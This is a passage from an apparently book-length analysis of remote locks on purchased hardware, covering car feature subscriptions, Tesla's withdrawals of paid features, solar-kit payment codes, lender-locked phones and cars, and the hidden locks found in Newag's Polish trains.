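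Any device that meters time could also check, before it starts, that the licence covers the full treatment. This works for a scan or radiotherapy session, which has a planned end. But a ventilator may have to run for weeks, and nobody can say beforehand how long a patient will need it.

Shutting such a device down completely over an unpaid bill or a failed renewal is indefensible. A grace period gives the hospital time to correct a mistake, but if the problem outlasts it, the question of whether to shut the machine down returns with the patient still attached. Reducing the machine's functions is safer only if everything the current patient needs keeps working, including the alarms and the ability to change settings as the patient's condition changes. The maker could instead let treatment continue and block the machine only when staff try to start a new patient on it. Even that could be dangerous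 during a shortage, so staff would still need an emergency override, with each use recorded so that the maker can pursue it afterwards.

These allowances weaken the lock, since a hospital could keep a machine running on one patient's record or misuse the override. The maker can accept that weakness when the hospital owes it money, because it knows where the hospital is and can send an invoice or sue. With a safety fault, however, continuing to run the machine may be more dangerous than stopping it. Even then, staff need a warning and time to move the patient to another machine, which a remote stop command would not give them.

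When a ventilator's service key expires, the machine keeps running, and the hospital may notice nothing until a part fails and its technician cannot recalibrate the machine. A rule that protects only treatment in progress would not cover this case. The hospital would also need a key that works for as long as it uses the machine, or a guarantee that someone else can issue one if the maker will not.

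## Paid and withdrawn features in cars

Around 2022, carmakers began widely selling monthly subscriptions for features such as heated seats. BMW dropped the best-known one after little more than a year. Unlike surgeons, who could pass VISX's fee on to their patients, drivers have to bear the cost themselves.

### BMW's heated seats

BMW launched heated-seat subscriptions in South Korea in July 2022 (Morris, 2022, *BMW jumps into microtransactions*). The factory had already fitted the heating elements, and a payment unlocked them. According to Carscoops, drivers got one free month, then could pay 24,000 won (about $18) a month, sign up for one or three years, or pay 533,000 won (about $406) for unlimited use.

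BMW's monthly fee for seat heating bought an operating licence for that single function, and the unlimited version was close to an activation key. If a driver stopped paying, BMW turned the heating off, according to CarSifu's *BMW stops charging monthly fee to activate seat heating after outcry*. The rest of the car still worked, whereas some lenders immobilise the whole vehicle over a missed payment.

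The news caused an outcry well beyond South Korea. BMW of North America responded that heated seats ordered with a car would carry no monthly fee in the United States, where the first functions offered would be a driving recorder and remote engine start. In September 2023 Pieter Nota, BMW's board member for sales and marketing, told the British magazine Autocar that the company would stop selling seat heating this way. From then on, BMWs would leave the factory either with working seat heating or without any. Nota explained that "user acceptance isn't that high", as Alaniz (2023) reported in *BMW Heated Seat Subscription Is Dead Due To Low Acceptance Rate*.

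Nota also said that customers felt they had "paid double", but denied that they had. According to BMW, a buyer who ordered a car without seat heating had not paid for it, so the later fee was the first payment. Customers replied that the heater was part of a car they had bought. One Reddit user quoted by CarSifu thought the charge was outrageous for a car that could cost a high five-figure sum.

BMW originally fitted heated seats in every car to simplify production and save money, since about 90 per cent of its customers ordered them anyway, according to The Drive. The low take-up of the later unlock is less surprising given this figure, because BMW could offer it only to the remaining tenth and to people who bought the car second-hand. Most of that tenth had already decided they could do without heated seats, so their lack of interest is poor evidence of what the public would pay for a function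 it wanted. The complaints are better evidence that people disliked the principle, since many came from people who had never been asked to pay.

### Extra power from the same motor

Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have charged for performance, which is more central to a car than a seat heater. Fortune (2022) reported in November that Mercedes would charge $1,200 a year for faster acceleration in two electric models, the EQE and the EQS. The upgrade needed no new parts. It would lift a software limit, improving performance by 20 to 24 per cent and cutting the time from 0 to 60 miles per hour by 0.8 to 0.9 seconds.

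Mercedes lowered the price of the upgrade when it went on sale in North America. InsideEVs listed a yearly price of $600 for the EQE and $900 for the EQS, and owners could also pay monthly or once for the lifetime of the car. In its announcement, Mercedes-Benz USA advertised up to 80 extra horsepower. The company may have cut the price because customers objected to the first one, or because it wanted a lower entry price for a less powerful model.

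Volkswagen followed in Britain in August 2025. It listed two versions of its ID.3 electric hatchback at 201 brake horsepower (bhp) and charged for access to the full 228, as Auto Express reported in *Forget Netflix, Volkswagen locks horsepower behind paid subscription*. The upgrade cost £16.50 a month, £165 a year or £649 for permanent access, according to *Volkswagen launches new £16.50 monthly subscription to unlock extra power* (Reeves, 2025).

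All three companies offered a permanent unlock as well as a subscription, so their prices show how long a driver would have to subscribe before buying outright became cheaper. BMW's Australian prices come from CarAdvice's *BMW heated seat subscription service ending overseas, Australian plans unclear*.

| Function | Monthly fee | Yearly fee | Permanent unlock | Monthly fees that add up to the permanent price |
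|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW heated seats, South Korea | ₩24,000 | not given | ₩533,000 | 22 |
| BMW heated seats, X1, Australia | A$29 | A$289 | A$589 | 20 |
| Mercedes EQE acceleration, US | $60 | $600 | $1,950 | 33 |
| Mercedes EQS acceleration, US | $90 | $900 | $2,950 | 33 |
| Volkswagen ID.3 power, UK | £16.50 | £165 | £649 | 39 |

A subscription can be cheaper for some people. An Australian who paid for seat heating in only four months of each year would take just over five winters to spend the price of the permanent unlock. Somebody who kept an ID.3 for three years would pay £495 in yearly fees, £154 less than the permanent price. The permanent upgrade stays with the car when the owner sells it, as Electrek noted in *Volkswagen is making some EV owners pay extra to unlock full potential*, so the owner might recover part of its price on resale.

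These sums did little to calm the reaction. Rogelberg (2025), in *Car buyers have to pay extra to unlock horsepower on Volkswagen vehicles*, called the subscription an "uphill battle" that had angered customers, but expected such offers to become more common. *VW's horsepower subscription is great for consumers* (2025), a satirical Top Gear column, mentioned that Volkswagen registers the car at 228 bhp from the factory. Subscribers therefore don't need to call their insurer, but owners who never pay for the upgrade still have to insure a 228 bhp car.

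### Services that continue after the sale

BMW still sells some features by subscription. Nota said the company would continue to sell software upgrades, either for a limited period or permanently, and cited parking functions as one example that customers accepted. On the current iX3, BMW offers subscriptions to a 360-degree camera view and a driver-assistance package. Alexandra Landers, BMW's head of product communications, has since conceded that heated seats were "probably not the best way to start", according to TechRadar's *New York bans monthly subscription fees for "built-in" car features*. She defended charging for anything that uses the cloud, saying that BMW has to pay for the computers behind it.

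Her defence rests on a real difference. A map service or an internet connection costs the company money every month and gives the driver something new, whereas a seat heater runs on the car's own electricity and needs nothing more from BMW. Many functions fall in between, such as a camera that the factory fits once but whose image-processing software engineers may continue to improve. Ford charges $49.99 a month, or $2,495 once, for its hands-free driving system, BlueCruise. At those prices the single payment becomes cheaper after about 50 months, longer than for any of the upgrades in the table.

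Carmakers' claims about demand for these services call for some caution. Nota and Landers were describing their own company's products, and General Motors was expressing a hope when it forecast in 2021 that subscriptions could bring in up to $25 billion a year by 2030. Still, the complaints against BMW centred on hardware already in the car, and BMW stopped charging for that hardware but kept its paid software.

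The recurring payment may also have mattered. Oscilloscope buyers accepted locked hardware when one payment unlocked it permanently, though Intel's customers objected even to a one-off charge for functions already on a processor. TechRadar reports that Tesla no longer lets drivers buy outright its Full Self-Driving package, which still requires the driver to supervise it.

### Functions withdrawn after resale

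A permanent unlock is worth less if the maker can undo it when the car changes hands. On 15 November 2019 Tesla sold a used 2017 Model S with two driver-assistance packages, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, at auction to a dealer, United Traders. Three days later Tesla checked the car remotely and decided that it should have neither package. A customer bought the car from the dealer on 20 December with both packages, and a software update removed them in January, according to the timeline in Electrek's *Tesla takes away Autopilot from used Model S sold through dealer* (2020).

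Alec bought the car from a dealer, who had bought it from Tesla at auction. Tesla did not mention in its auction disclosure statement that it would remove anything, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Remotely Removes Autopilot Features From Customer's Used Tesla Without Any Notice* (2020). The dealer told Jalopnik that he had used the self-driving functions several times and that they worked.

Tesla told Alec that an audit had found cars "incorrectly configured" with versions of Autopilot their owners had not bought. It had checked his purchase history, found no payment for Full Self-Driving and offered to sell it to him. CarAdvice reported that Alec asked whether he could buy another used Model S with the packages and have Tesla deactivate them in return for a credit. Tesla, which had removed the features from his own car without compensation, refused.

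Tesla did not answer Jalopnik's repeated questions. But it restored the functions within a week of Jalopnik's report, according to The Next Web's *Tesla finally returns Autopilot to second-hand Model S owner* (2020).

The second case concerned the battery of a 2013 Model S, which originally stored 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy. When the battery failed while the first owner had the car, Tesla replaced it under warranty with a 90 kWh one, probably because it had no smaller ones left, and let the car use the full capacity. The car then had two more owners.

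In 2022 the car's third owner took it to a Tesla service centre for a new computer, because the old one depended on a mobile network that was closing. After the visit, Tesla told him that it had found an error in the car's configuration and would send a correction. Electrek reported that this "fix" turned the car back into a 60 kWh model and cut its range by about 80 miles. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Backtracks On Asking $4.5K To Unlock Model S Range*, Tesla then asked for $4,500 to restore the range.

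Jason Hughes, who runs a Tesla components business and had tried to help the owner, described the case on Twitter on 26 July. Tesla restored the range for free, and autoevolution mentioned a second car with the same problem.

In the battery case, unlike the first case, Tesla could argue that nobody had ever paid it for the extra 30 kWh, which the car's first owner got by luck. But Tesla had left the larger battery unlocked for years, and the third owner had bought a car with that range. He could test the car before buying it but could not see which configuration Tesla considered correct. In both cases, the seller and buyer relied on what the car did, while Tesla relied on its own records, and only Tesla could change the car to match them.

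Both owners recovered their functions after publicity, and neither report describes a formal procedure for contesting the change. Someone without help from a journalist or a well-known engineer might have had to pay. A maker could avoid most such disputes by telling the seller before a sale which functions it regards as unpaid. After the sale, it would have to honour any function it had let the buyer see.

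Ordinary subscriptions can surprise used-car buyers too. The German motoring club ADAC warns that free periods usually cover only the first owner, according to BMWBLOG's *New York Bans Monthly Fees For Heated Seats Your Car Already Has* (2026). ADAC wants subscriptions to pass to the next owner and prices to be visible without an account. BMW's South Korean store required a local login before it would show the price of seat heating.

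### Unlocking a Tesla from the inside

Owners could also try to unlock features themselves. In August 2023, three doctoral students at the Technische Universität Berlin and an independent researcher, Oleg Drokin, presented a way to do this at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Their slides, *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023), list activating locked features as one reason to attack a car, along with curiosity and the wish to replace its software.

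The team attacked the infotainment computer, which runs the screen and handles paid upgrades. On recent Teslas, this computer used an AMD processor with a small security processor inside it. Tesla's secure boot check relied on the security processor carrying out every instruction. The researchers showed that disturbing the security processor's power supply could make it skip an instruction and accept altered software.

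The method required physical access to the computer's circuit board, which an owner has. According to *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Theft of In-Car Paid Features* (2023), it also required some training in electronic engineering.

Tesla could not easily repair the weakness because it lay in the processor's hardware, which a software update cannot change. Rollback protection does not help either, because the vulnerable chip has to enforce it. Tesla would have had to replace the processor in cars already on the road. The Drive's *Tesla Hackers Find 'Unpatchable' Jailbreak to Unlock Paid Features for Free* (2023) described the attack as possibly the first lasting jailbreak of a Tesla.

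According to TechSpot (2023), researchers unlocked extra connectivity, faster acceleration and the $300 heated rear seats option in a Tesla. Engadget reported in *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* that the method could also unlock the driver-assistance package, but not that the researchers had done so.

The flaw was a class break, but exploiting it took more work than typing a forged code into a Rigol oscilloscope, because someone had to open each Tesla and work on its electronics. A workshop could charge for doing this. Few owners would bother for a $300 seat heater, but a more expensive upgrade would be more tempting. Tesla might also notice the change. In a 2019 audit, Tesla compared what cars were running with what customers had bought, and a similar check could expose an unlocked car unless the altered software sent false reports.

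### Laws on installed hardware

On 23 November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a ban on subscriptions for some functions already built into a car. She had vetoed an earlier version in December 2025, after the legislature passed it that June (Plural Policy, *S 5708*, 2025). The new law takes effect in February 2027. The enacted text points to 21 February, but the governor's announcement gave 27 February (*New York bars subscription fees for some built-in car features*, 2026).

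The ban covers a convenience or safety function that meets two conditions. Its hardware must already be in the car when the customer buys or leases it, and the function must work after activation without further cost to, or support from, the carmaker, the dealer or an outside provider. Heated seats are the law's own example. The ban does not apply to:

- navigation updates, infotainment and satellite radio;
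- in-car Wi-Fi, telematics (data sent to and from the car) and roadside assistance;
- driver assistance or automation that depends on software;
- connected services that need a mobile or other data network to keep working.

The exemptions may allow most existing charges to continue. Roland Rust, a marketing academic at the University of Maryland, told Hooke (2026, *NYS law restricts subscription fees for built-in car features*) that most car subscriptions are based on software, so many might escape the ban. Padeanu notes in *New York Bans Car Subscriptions For Features Your Car Already Has* that the governor's announcement named hands-free driving as a target, although the law appears to exempt it.

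The ban applies less clearly to power upgrades. TechRadar expects it to cover them, but a carmaker could argue that more horsepower is neither a convenience nor a safety function. It might also claim that extra strain on the motor raises its warranty costs, and that this counts as a continuing cost.

BMWBLOG interprets the law as also allowing one-off payments, so a carmaker could still fit seat heaters in every car, lock them and sell a permanent unlock. New York's lawmakers therefore objected to the recurring fee, not to the feature lock.

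The penalty is not large either. The state can fine a company up to $250 "per point of sale" for each violation, but the law does not define how to count violations. If a subscription counted as one violation, Mercedes would recover the full $250 with the third monthly payment for an EQS. It would lose money on the subscription from the start if every payment counted as a new violation. New York's Department of State can settle the question when it writes the enforcement rules.

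Other states have considered similar bans without getting as far. New Jersey lawmakers introduced a bill in September 2022 and a new one, S568, in January 2026. LegiPlex's *New Jersey Senate Bill S568* (2026) lists no action on the new bill since its introduction. According to the LegiPlex summary, S568 covers driver assistance if the function works without further cost, so it would apply to some charges that New York exempts. New Hampshire's HB 1146 would forbid companies to offer or require subscriptions for installed features, according to New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1146 (2026) Detail* (2026).

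A Hawaii bill, HB 2462, used a different test, based on whether the function could run on the hardware and software already in the car without an outside network, according to the text from the Hawaii State Legislature. Under that wording, a carmaker could not justify a fee with a small support cost, although the bill also contained New York's exemptions for software and connected services. Civil Beat's *HB 2462* (2026) shows that a committee recommended deferring the bill.

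New York's ban on offering certain subscriptions would not have helped either Tesla owner, because Tesla removed functions from cars that people had already bought and asked for a single payment to restore them.

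## Solar kits, phones and cars that stop when a payment is missed

Some lenders use a harsher lock than BMW's and disable the whole device until the borrower pays. Under a pay-as-you-go plan in Uganda, for example, a household could put down $5 to $10 and take home a small solar kit that powered some lamps and a radio and charged phones. It paid off the rest in small amounts by mobile phone. If a payment was late, the battery stopped supplying electricity until the next payment arrived.

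### Operating licences typed on a keypad

A lender could control each kit through a built-in mobile modem, but the kit would need network coverage. In *Introduction to OpenPAYGO Tokens*, EnAccess, a foundation that funds open-source energy technology, puts the cost at about $3 to $15 for the modem and $0.50 to $5 a month for the connection. EnAccess says typed codes are probably the most common method. The customer pays, receives a code, for example by text message, and enters it on a keypad, so the kit never needs a connection.

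OpenPAYGO Token is a free, published scheme of this kind. The company Solaris Offgrid developed it with money from EnAccess, according to PaygOps' *Solaris Offgrid & EnAccess partner to release an open source PAYGO token* (2019). Each code is a licence to operate the hardware for a number of days, and the lender is the licensing authority.

At the factory, the maker stores a secret key, a random nine-digit starting code and a counter in each kit. The lender's server holds the same three items. EnAccess' *Setting up OpenPAYGO Tokens* explains how the two sides use them:

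1. When the customer pays, the server raises its count for that kit by one.
2. The server adds the number of days to the last three digits of the starting code. If the code ends in 789 and the customer has bought 29 days, the new ending is 818. (If the sum passes 999, the server subtracts 1,000.)
3. It scrambles the result with a function that depends on the secret key, and repeats this as many times as the count. For the tenth code, it applies the function ten times.
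4. It puts 818 back at the end of the scrambled number and sends the customer the nine digits.
5. The kit subtracts 789 from the last three digits and gets 29 days. It then repeats the server's calculation for each of the next 30 counts and compares the results with the typed code.
6. If one matches, the kit adds the days and moves its counter up to that count. If none does, it refuses the code.

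A used code fails because the kit's counter has already passed it, and a neighbour's code fails because it comes from a different starting code. The kit checks codes up to 30 counts ahead because customers sometimes lose codes or never enter them.

The last three digits can also carry an instruction. One value removes the lock permanently, so a lender can use it after the final instalment. Another type of code sets the number of remaining days instead of adding to it, which lets the lender correct a mistake or lock the kit again. But the customer has to type that code too, and few people would knowingly cut off their own electricity. EnAccess' *Customization of OpenPAYGO Tokens* therefore advises lenders who have taken days away to keep sending this type of code with later payments until the customer has made up the difference.

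The kit needs a clock to count down the days, but the clock doesn't have to track the date. EnAccess' *Requirements for OpenPAYGO Tokens* specifies only that the clock advance by one every second and drift by less than about six hours a year. If the owner can disconnect the main battery, a backup battery has to keep the clock running.

### The chance of guessing a code

A nine-digit code holds about 30 bits, which is too few for a safe signature. Even the 140 bits in Rigol's activation keys were too few. OpenPAYGO therefore uses the same secret to make and check codes, and the length of the code protects the kit only against guessing.

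There are a billion nine-digit codes, but someone who wants a particular result, such as a permanent unlock, already knows how the last three digits relate to the starting code and has to guess only the other six. Those six digits have a million combinations, of which the kit accepts 30, one for each count ahead. Each guess therefore has a 30 in a million chance of success, or about 1 in 33,000.

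Those odds would not protect a kit that allowed unlimited attempts. EnAccess recommends a one-minute wait after the first wrong code, doubling after each further mistake up to 512 minutes. The table shows how long random guessing would take on average, with and without the full wait.

| Codes the kit accepts | Chance per guess | Average time with a 512-minute wait | Average time at one guess a second |
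|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 97 years | 28 hours |
| 30 | 1 in 33,333 | 32 years | 9 hours |
| 130 | 1 in 7,692 | 7.5 years | 2 hours |

The last row applies to an optional type of code that brings the kit's counter back into line with the server's. The kit searches a wider range for these codes. *Open Source PAYGO Token Security Audit* (David, 2019) also gives 32 years for an ordinary code, but treats this average as the time needed to be certain of success. Random guessing would have worked by then in about 63 per cent of cases. The mistake hardly matters for a product worth between $10 and $1,000. It is much more important that the wait continues even if somebody disconnects the battery.

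David worked for Solaris Offgrid, though an outside specialist reviewed his audit. He considered the codes safe and was more worried about the hardware. The scheme depends on the owner not altering the clock or the wiring that carries the payment status to the rest of the kit. Someone with electronic skills could alter either one, but would have to work on each kit separately, which is seldom worth the effort for a cheap product.

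EnAccess recommends a different key for every kit but allows a manufacturer to use one key for all of them, for convenience. A shared key is more dangerous because anyone who extracted it from one kit could work out codes for the others with little further effort, which would be a class break for the lender.

### An experiment with school-fee loans in Uganda

In *Digital Collateral* (2021), Gertler, Green and Wolfram tested whether such a lock makes people repay. They worked with Fenix International, then the largest seller of solar kits in Uganda, which also offered cash loans to customers who had finished paying for their kits. A borrower could use the kit as security, which meant it would lock again if they fell behind on the new loan.

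In May 2019 the researchers sent text messages to 27,081 customers offering a loan for school fees, and 3,300 replied that they were interested. The loan was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings ($81), about 6 per cent of an average household's yearly income. Borrowers paid a deposit of 50,000 shillings and then 3,000 a day for 100 days. The researchers divided the interested customers at random into four groups:

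- The first group received an offer of a loan secured by the lock.
- The second received the same offer without the lock.
- The third received the offer with the lock, but those who accepted learned afterwards that Fenix would not use it.
- The fourth received no offer.

Members of the third group had accepted the threat of a lock, like those in the first, but faced no lock if they missed payments. Any difference between the first and third groups therefore comes from the lock's pressure on borrowers, and any difference between the second and third comes from the kind of people who accept a locked loan.

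Borrowers took out 1,031 loans. After 200 days, 66 per cent of those with the lock had repaid in full, compared with 47 per cent of those without it. The researchers attribute about two thirds of this 19-percentage-point difference to pressure and one third to selection, although the selection effect was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

The journal version of the paper, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024), puts the increase in the lender's rate of return at 49 percentage points, while the 2023 revision of the working paper put it at 38 points a year. The locked loans in the experiment still lost money, returning –3.7 per cent a month against –6.9 per cent for the unlocked ones, according to the working paper. Fenix's earlier locked loans had returned 5.1 per cent a month, but those went to customers with better payment records, while the experiment included riskier customers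 and lent them larger sums. The lock reduced losses, but the lender still had to choose borrowers carefully. Requiring a deposit can help with that. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2026) found in *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets* that riskier borrowers were less likely to accept a loan that required one.

### What borrowers gained and gave up

Most people who wanted the loan without the lock also wanted it with the lock. Among customers the researchers reached by telephone, 44 per cent of those offered the locked loan took it, compared with 51 per cent of those offered the unlocked one. Those who valued their electricity most were the least willing to risk losing it, which suggests that borrowers understood the terms. But they had few other ways to borrow. Only 9 per cent of surveyed households that received no offer obtained a school-fee loan over the same period. The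 median borrower in the experiment paid interest equivalent to 92 per cent a year.

The loans helped children go to school. In a household with three school-aged children, a loan offer raised the share enrolled from 88 to 91 per cent and spending on schooling by about a quarter. The gains were similar in all three groups that received an offer, so they came from the credit rather than the lock. The lock contributed to them only if lenders would refuse to make such loans without it, as the losses on unlocked loans suggest they would.

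The median borrower with a locked loan had no power from the kit for 50 of the first 200 days, and a quarter of these borrowers had none for about 156 days or more. Some may have chosen not to pay on days when they did not need light, as the contract allowed, but others probably had no money. The lock cuts off both groups, and a locked kit, unlike a repossessed one, has no resale value for the lender. In the researchers' theoretical model, a stronger lock can therefore leave people worse off overall, even though more of them pay.

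The researchers found no sign that the loans damaged households' finances, but they did not measure everything the households consumed or try to value the overall gain. Their sample also favoured the lock. Everyone in it had already paid for one kit under the same system and knew what a locked kit was like, whereas most people who meet such a lock are buying the device for the first time. Losing a few lamps is also a milder penalty than losing a phone or the car someone drives to work.

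### Phones locked by lenders

PayJoy, a San Francisco company, has offered credit on smartphones with a remote lock since 2016. It has large operations in Mexico and, like Fenix, lets customers who have paid off the device use it as security for a cash loan. Lending on phones with remote locks is widespread in India, particularly at two of the largest consumer lenders, Bajaj Finserv and TVS Credit, according to Paul Gertler and colleagues. In *Do digital technologies offer a better way to loan people money?* (2024), a press release about the experiment, Gertler suggested that laptops, refrigerators and televisions could be financed the same way.

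Locking a phone can make repayment harder. Solar customers pay for their kits by phone, but someone whose phone is locked may lose both the means of paying and the calls that bring in work. The Reserve Bank of India has written rules, effective from 1 January 2027, to limit this damage (Kumar, 2026, *RBI curbs coercive loan recovery practices*). Under these rules, banks may lock only a device they financed, so they cannot disable a phone over a missed home loan payment.

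The rules also set a timetable, according to Business Today's *Can banks lock your smartphone for missing an EMI?* (an EMI is a monthly loan instalment). A bank must first send notices, and may restrict non-essential functions only once a payment is 30 days late. After 60 days, it may apply the full restrictions in the loan agreement, including blocking outgoing calls. Incoming calls, text messages and the emergency function must always work, and the restrictions must not stop the borrower from doing their job. *Can banks control your phones if you fail to pay loan installments?* reported that an earlier draft also protected internet access. Business Today does not list internet access among the functions protected in the final version, though a borrower who works online could argue that the rule about jobs covers it.

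The Reserve Bank also expected wrongful locks and late unlocking. Once the borrower has paid what is due, the bank has an hour to restore the phone. If it causes a longer delay, it owes ₹250 for each hour, up to the amount of the loan. For a phone bought with a ₹15,000 loan, the bank would reach that limit after 60 hours. Banks and their technology suppliers may not read a borrower's contacts, messages, photographs or location history, even if the locking software makes this possible.

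### The cars in Austin

American lenders use a similar lock on cars sold to people with poor credit. A device connected to the ignition prevents the engine from starting when a payment is late. Gertler and colleagues cite a count of more than two million vehicles with such devices. They also mention a Ford patent application for a milder version that would turn off the air conditioning, stereo or cruise control.

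Texas Auto Center, a car dealer in Austin, required customers who would not otherwise have qualified for credit to accept one of these devices under the dashboard, according to the ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack*. An employee signed in to a web service called Webtech Plus and picked a customer from a database. The service then sent a command over a pager network to sound the horn or disable the ignition, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Disgruntled hacker remotely disables 100 cars*.

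In early 2010, more than 100 of the dealer's customers found their cars would not start or their horns would not stop honking. Police said some had to call tow trucks and missed a day's pay (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*). The dealer's manager said customers could silence the horns only by removing the battery.

On 17 March police arrested a 20-year-old former employee and charged him with breach of computer security, a felony. The dealer had closed his account when it laid him off, but he allegedly signed in with a colleague's password. According to a Wired report quoted in Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, the intruder first searched for particular customers, then found he could call up the full list of 1,100 people with the device and started working through it in alphabetical order.

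The dealer at first blamed a technical fault. The attack ended only when the dealer reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

Changing every password that a departing employee might know would have closed this route. A second login step, such as a code sent to the colleague's phone, probably would have too. Neither would stop an employee who still had a valid account. To stop such an employee, the service would have had to limit what one account could do, for example by refusing to stop a car whose owner was up to date with payments, or by requiring a second person to approve each command. A daily limit of ten cars would also have helped. An intruder would have needed 110 days to reach everyone on the list, which would have given the dealer time to check the record of commands and see that the cars were being disabled remotely.

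### A stolen login and a stolen key

With typed codes, the same intruder could have done customers much less harm. Someone who broke into a solar lender's server could not switch off kits directly, because a kit changes only when its owner types something in. The intruder could send a bad code to anyone waiting for one after paying, but everyone else would keep the days they had already bought. The intruder could also stop the server from issuing codes. If 1,100 customers each bought a week at a time, with purchases spread evenly across the days, about 157 kits would go dark on each day of the failure. That is more than the number of cars disabled in Austin, but the first complaints would give the lender some warning. All the kits would go dark only if the failure lasted about a week.

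An intruder who copied the secret keys and starting codes could sell permanent unlock codes for every kit on the server's list. This would do more lasting damage, but to the lender instead of its customers. The Austin dealer could end the attack on its system by changing passwords, but a solar lender cannot send new keys to kits that have no connection. It would have to visit each customer or accept that some would stop paying.

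## Polish trains that would not start after independent maintenance

Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-west Poland, bought Impuls electric trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag. Several of the trains stopped working in 2022, and researchers working for a repair workshop reported that the control software contained hidden locks. Newag denies having put them there. Unlike the borrowers in Uganda and Austin, who accepted a lock before they took home the solar kit or the car, the railway knew of no lock when it bought the trains.

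### A cheaper bid and trains that stopped

The railway bought eleven Impuls trains in 2016. Each needed a major overhaul after a million kilometres, and Newag's warranty had expired by then, so the railway invited bids (Redford, q3k and MrTick, *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, talk, December 2023). An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won with a bid of about $5.5 million. Newag had bid about $750,000 more (BadCyber, *Dieselgate, but for trains*, 2023).

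SPS took the first train apart, had the parts checked and put it back together, following Newag's manual of some 20,000 pages. The train's computer showed that everything was ready, but the inverters, which feed the motors, supplied no voltage. The same thing happened with a second train. SPS then tried to tow one of them with a working Impuls, but that train also stopped as soon as staff connected the two, and nobody has explained why. In Szczecin, another workshop had the same problem with another operator's Impuls.

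Six of the railway's longest trains were soon out of service, so passengers had to crowd into shorter ones. SPS faced penalties of more than $1,000 a day for each delayed train. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but SPS found no mention of one in the manual. People in the industry became suspicious when trains that SPS had never serviced also stopped after ten days in a shed, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023), which cites the news site Onet.

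### How the researchers got a train moving

Someone at SPS searched the web for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a team known for winning computer security contests. Two of its members, Michał Kowalczyk (Redford) and Sergiusz Bazański (q3k), took the job with Jakub Stępniewicz (MrTick), who knew industrial automation. The control computer's official tools let engineers load software but not read it back. This protection failed because the computer's debugging interface allowed reading.

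The researchers compared memory from working and stranded trains and found differences in the stored values. By August 2022 the railway was about to end SPS's contract and had announced it would visit the workshop at 9:30 one morning. The researchers got a train to start at 8:42 that morning, and SPS kept the contract.

The researchers had changed settings without modifying the program. Woźniak writes in *Newag admits*, an article critical of the company, that a modified program would have needed new certification before the train could legally run on public tracks. The researchers needed months more to work out why the trains had stopped. They notified the authorities before presenting their findings publicly at a security conference in Warsaw on 5 December 2023.

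### The conditions in the control software

BadCyber reports that the researchers analysed software from 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24 of them, although its figures for individual places add up to only 26 trains. Almost every train had a different version of the software, and BadCyber does not give a count for each condition.

| Finding | What the researchers reported | Where they found it |
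|---|---|---|
| Location | The train locks after at least ten days in one of several workshop areas | One version of the software |
| Standstill | The train locks after a set number of days without moving | More than one train |
| Replaced part | The train locks if a component's serial number changes | Number not given |
| Distance | The train fails after a million kilometres | One train |
| Date | The computer reports a false compressor fault from 21 November | One train |
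| Hidden unlock | A sequence of button presses lifts the lock | Number not given |
| Modem | The computer sends the state of the lock to a device with a mobile connection | One train |

The location rule is the hardest to explain as an accident. It listed the boundaries of seven areas, the narrowest about 40 by 550 metres. One was next to Bydgoszcz's main station, at a site belonging to PESA, a competing train maker with its own maintenance centre. A train stopping at the station overnight would not have set off the lock, because the rule required a stay of ten days. Another area was Newag's own site, where a further condition had to hold, presumably so that someone could test the lock.

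A lock triggered only by standing still also disables trains that are merely idle, as the operators noticed. With a list of workshops added, the lock would affect mainly trains under repair by Newag's competitors. But this rule relied on location data, and the operator Koleje Mazowieckie got round it by disconnecting the satellite receiver, according to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*. This kept the lock from receiving a signal it needed, much as an owner might block a stop command.

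The date rule mistakenly checked the day, month and year separately. It locked the train when the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021, which limited the lock to 21 to 30 November and 21 to 31 December, or 21 days a year. If the programmer had compared whole dates, the train would have stayed locked from 21 November 2021 onwards. An independent workshop was due to service it that month. The train went in early and returned to work only in January 2022, so nobody saw the fault until 21 November 2022. Woźniak identifies the train as 31WE-015 and confirms that it locks and recovers twice a year. The researchers did not remove this lock because that would have meant changing the program.

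The hidden unlock suggests that someone expected to need to unlock these trains. According to BadCyber, after the media reported that an Impuls was running again, the trains received an update that removed the hidden unlock. If so, whoever wrote the update knew about it. The modem is weaker evidence because, although it could have transmitted whether a train was locked, the researchers did not show that anyone had used it to lock one.

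### Newag's account

Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?", 2025) denies that the company ever introduced anything designed to cause failures or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that maintenance makes up only about 5 per cent of Newag's business, while every breakdown harms the reputation for reliability that the company needs to sell new trains.

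According to Newag, the railway and SPS caused their own difficulties. Newag says the railway never obtained the control software or a licence for it, and chose SPS on price alone. It says SPS asked the railway for the software only in April 2022, after its deadline had passed, and never asked Newag for a licence. Newag also says that an overhaul at this level requires software and technical documents besides the maintenance manual, and that the rail regulator had repeatedly told operators to settle such matters in their purchase contracts. It accuses SPS of fitting unsuitable wheels and brake discs to other trains, and says a court confirmed the complaint about the discs.

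Newag's other argument is safety. A European standard governs changes to railway control software, and Newag says that unauthorised changes could disable safety systems. It wants any train with such changes withdrawn until the software licence holder has checked it. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reported that Newag had demanded that the trains fixed by the researchers be taken out of service. Newag also warns that other manufacturers use the same controllers, so a public talk about them might help saboteurs.

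Newag first accused SPS of tampering on 26 May 2022, citing data from a train's recorder. This was about three months before the researchers started a train. SPS denied the accusation the next day. Newag reported suspected tampering with the distance record to prosecutors in June 2022, and in April 2023 it alerted Poland's internal security and military counter-intelligence services to interference with the control system.

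### Who could have written the locks
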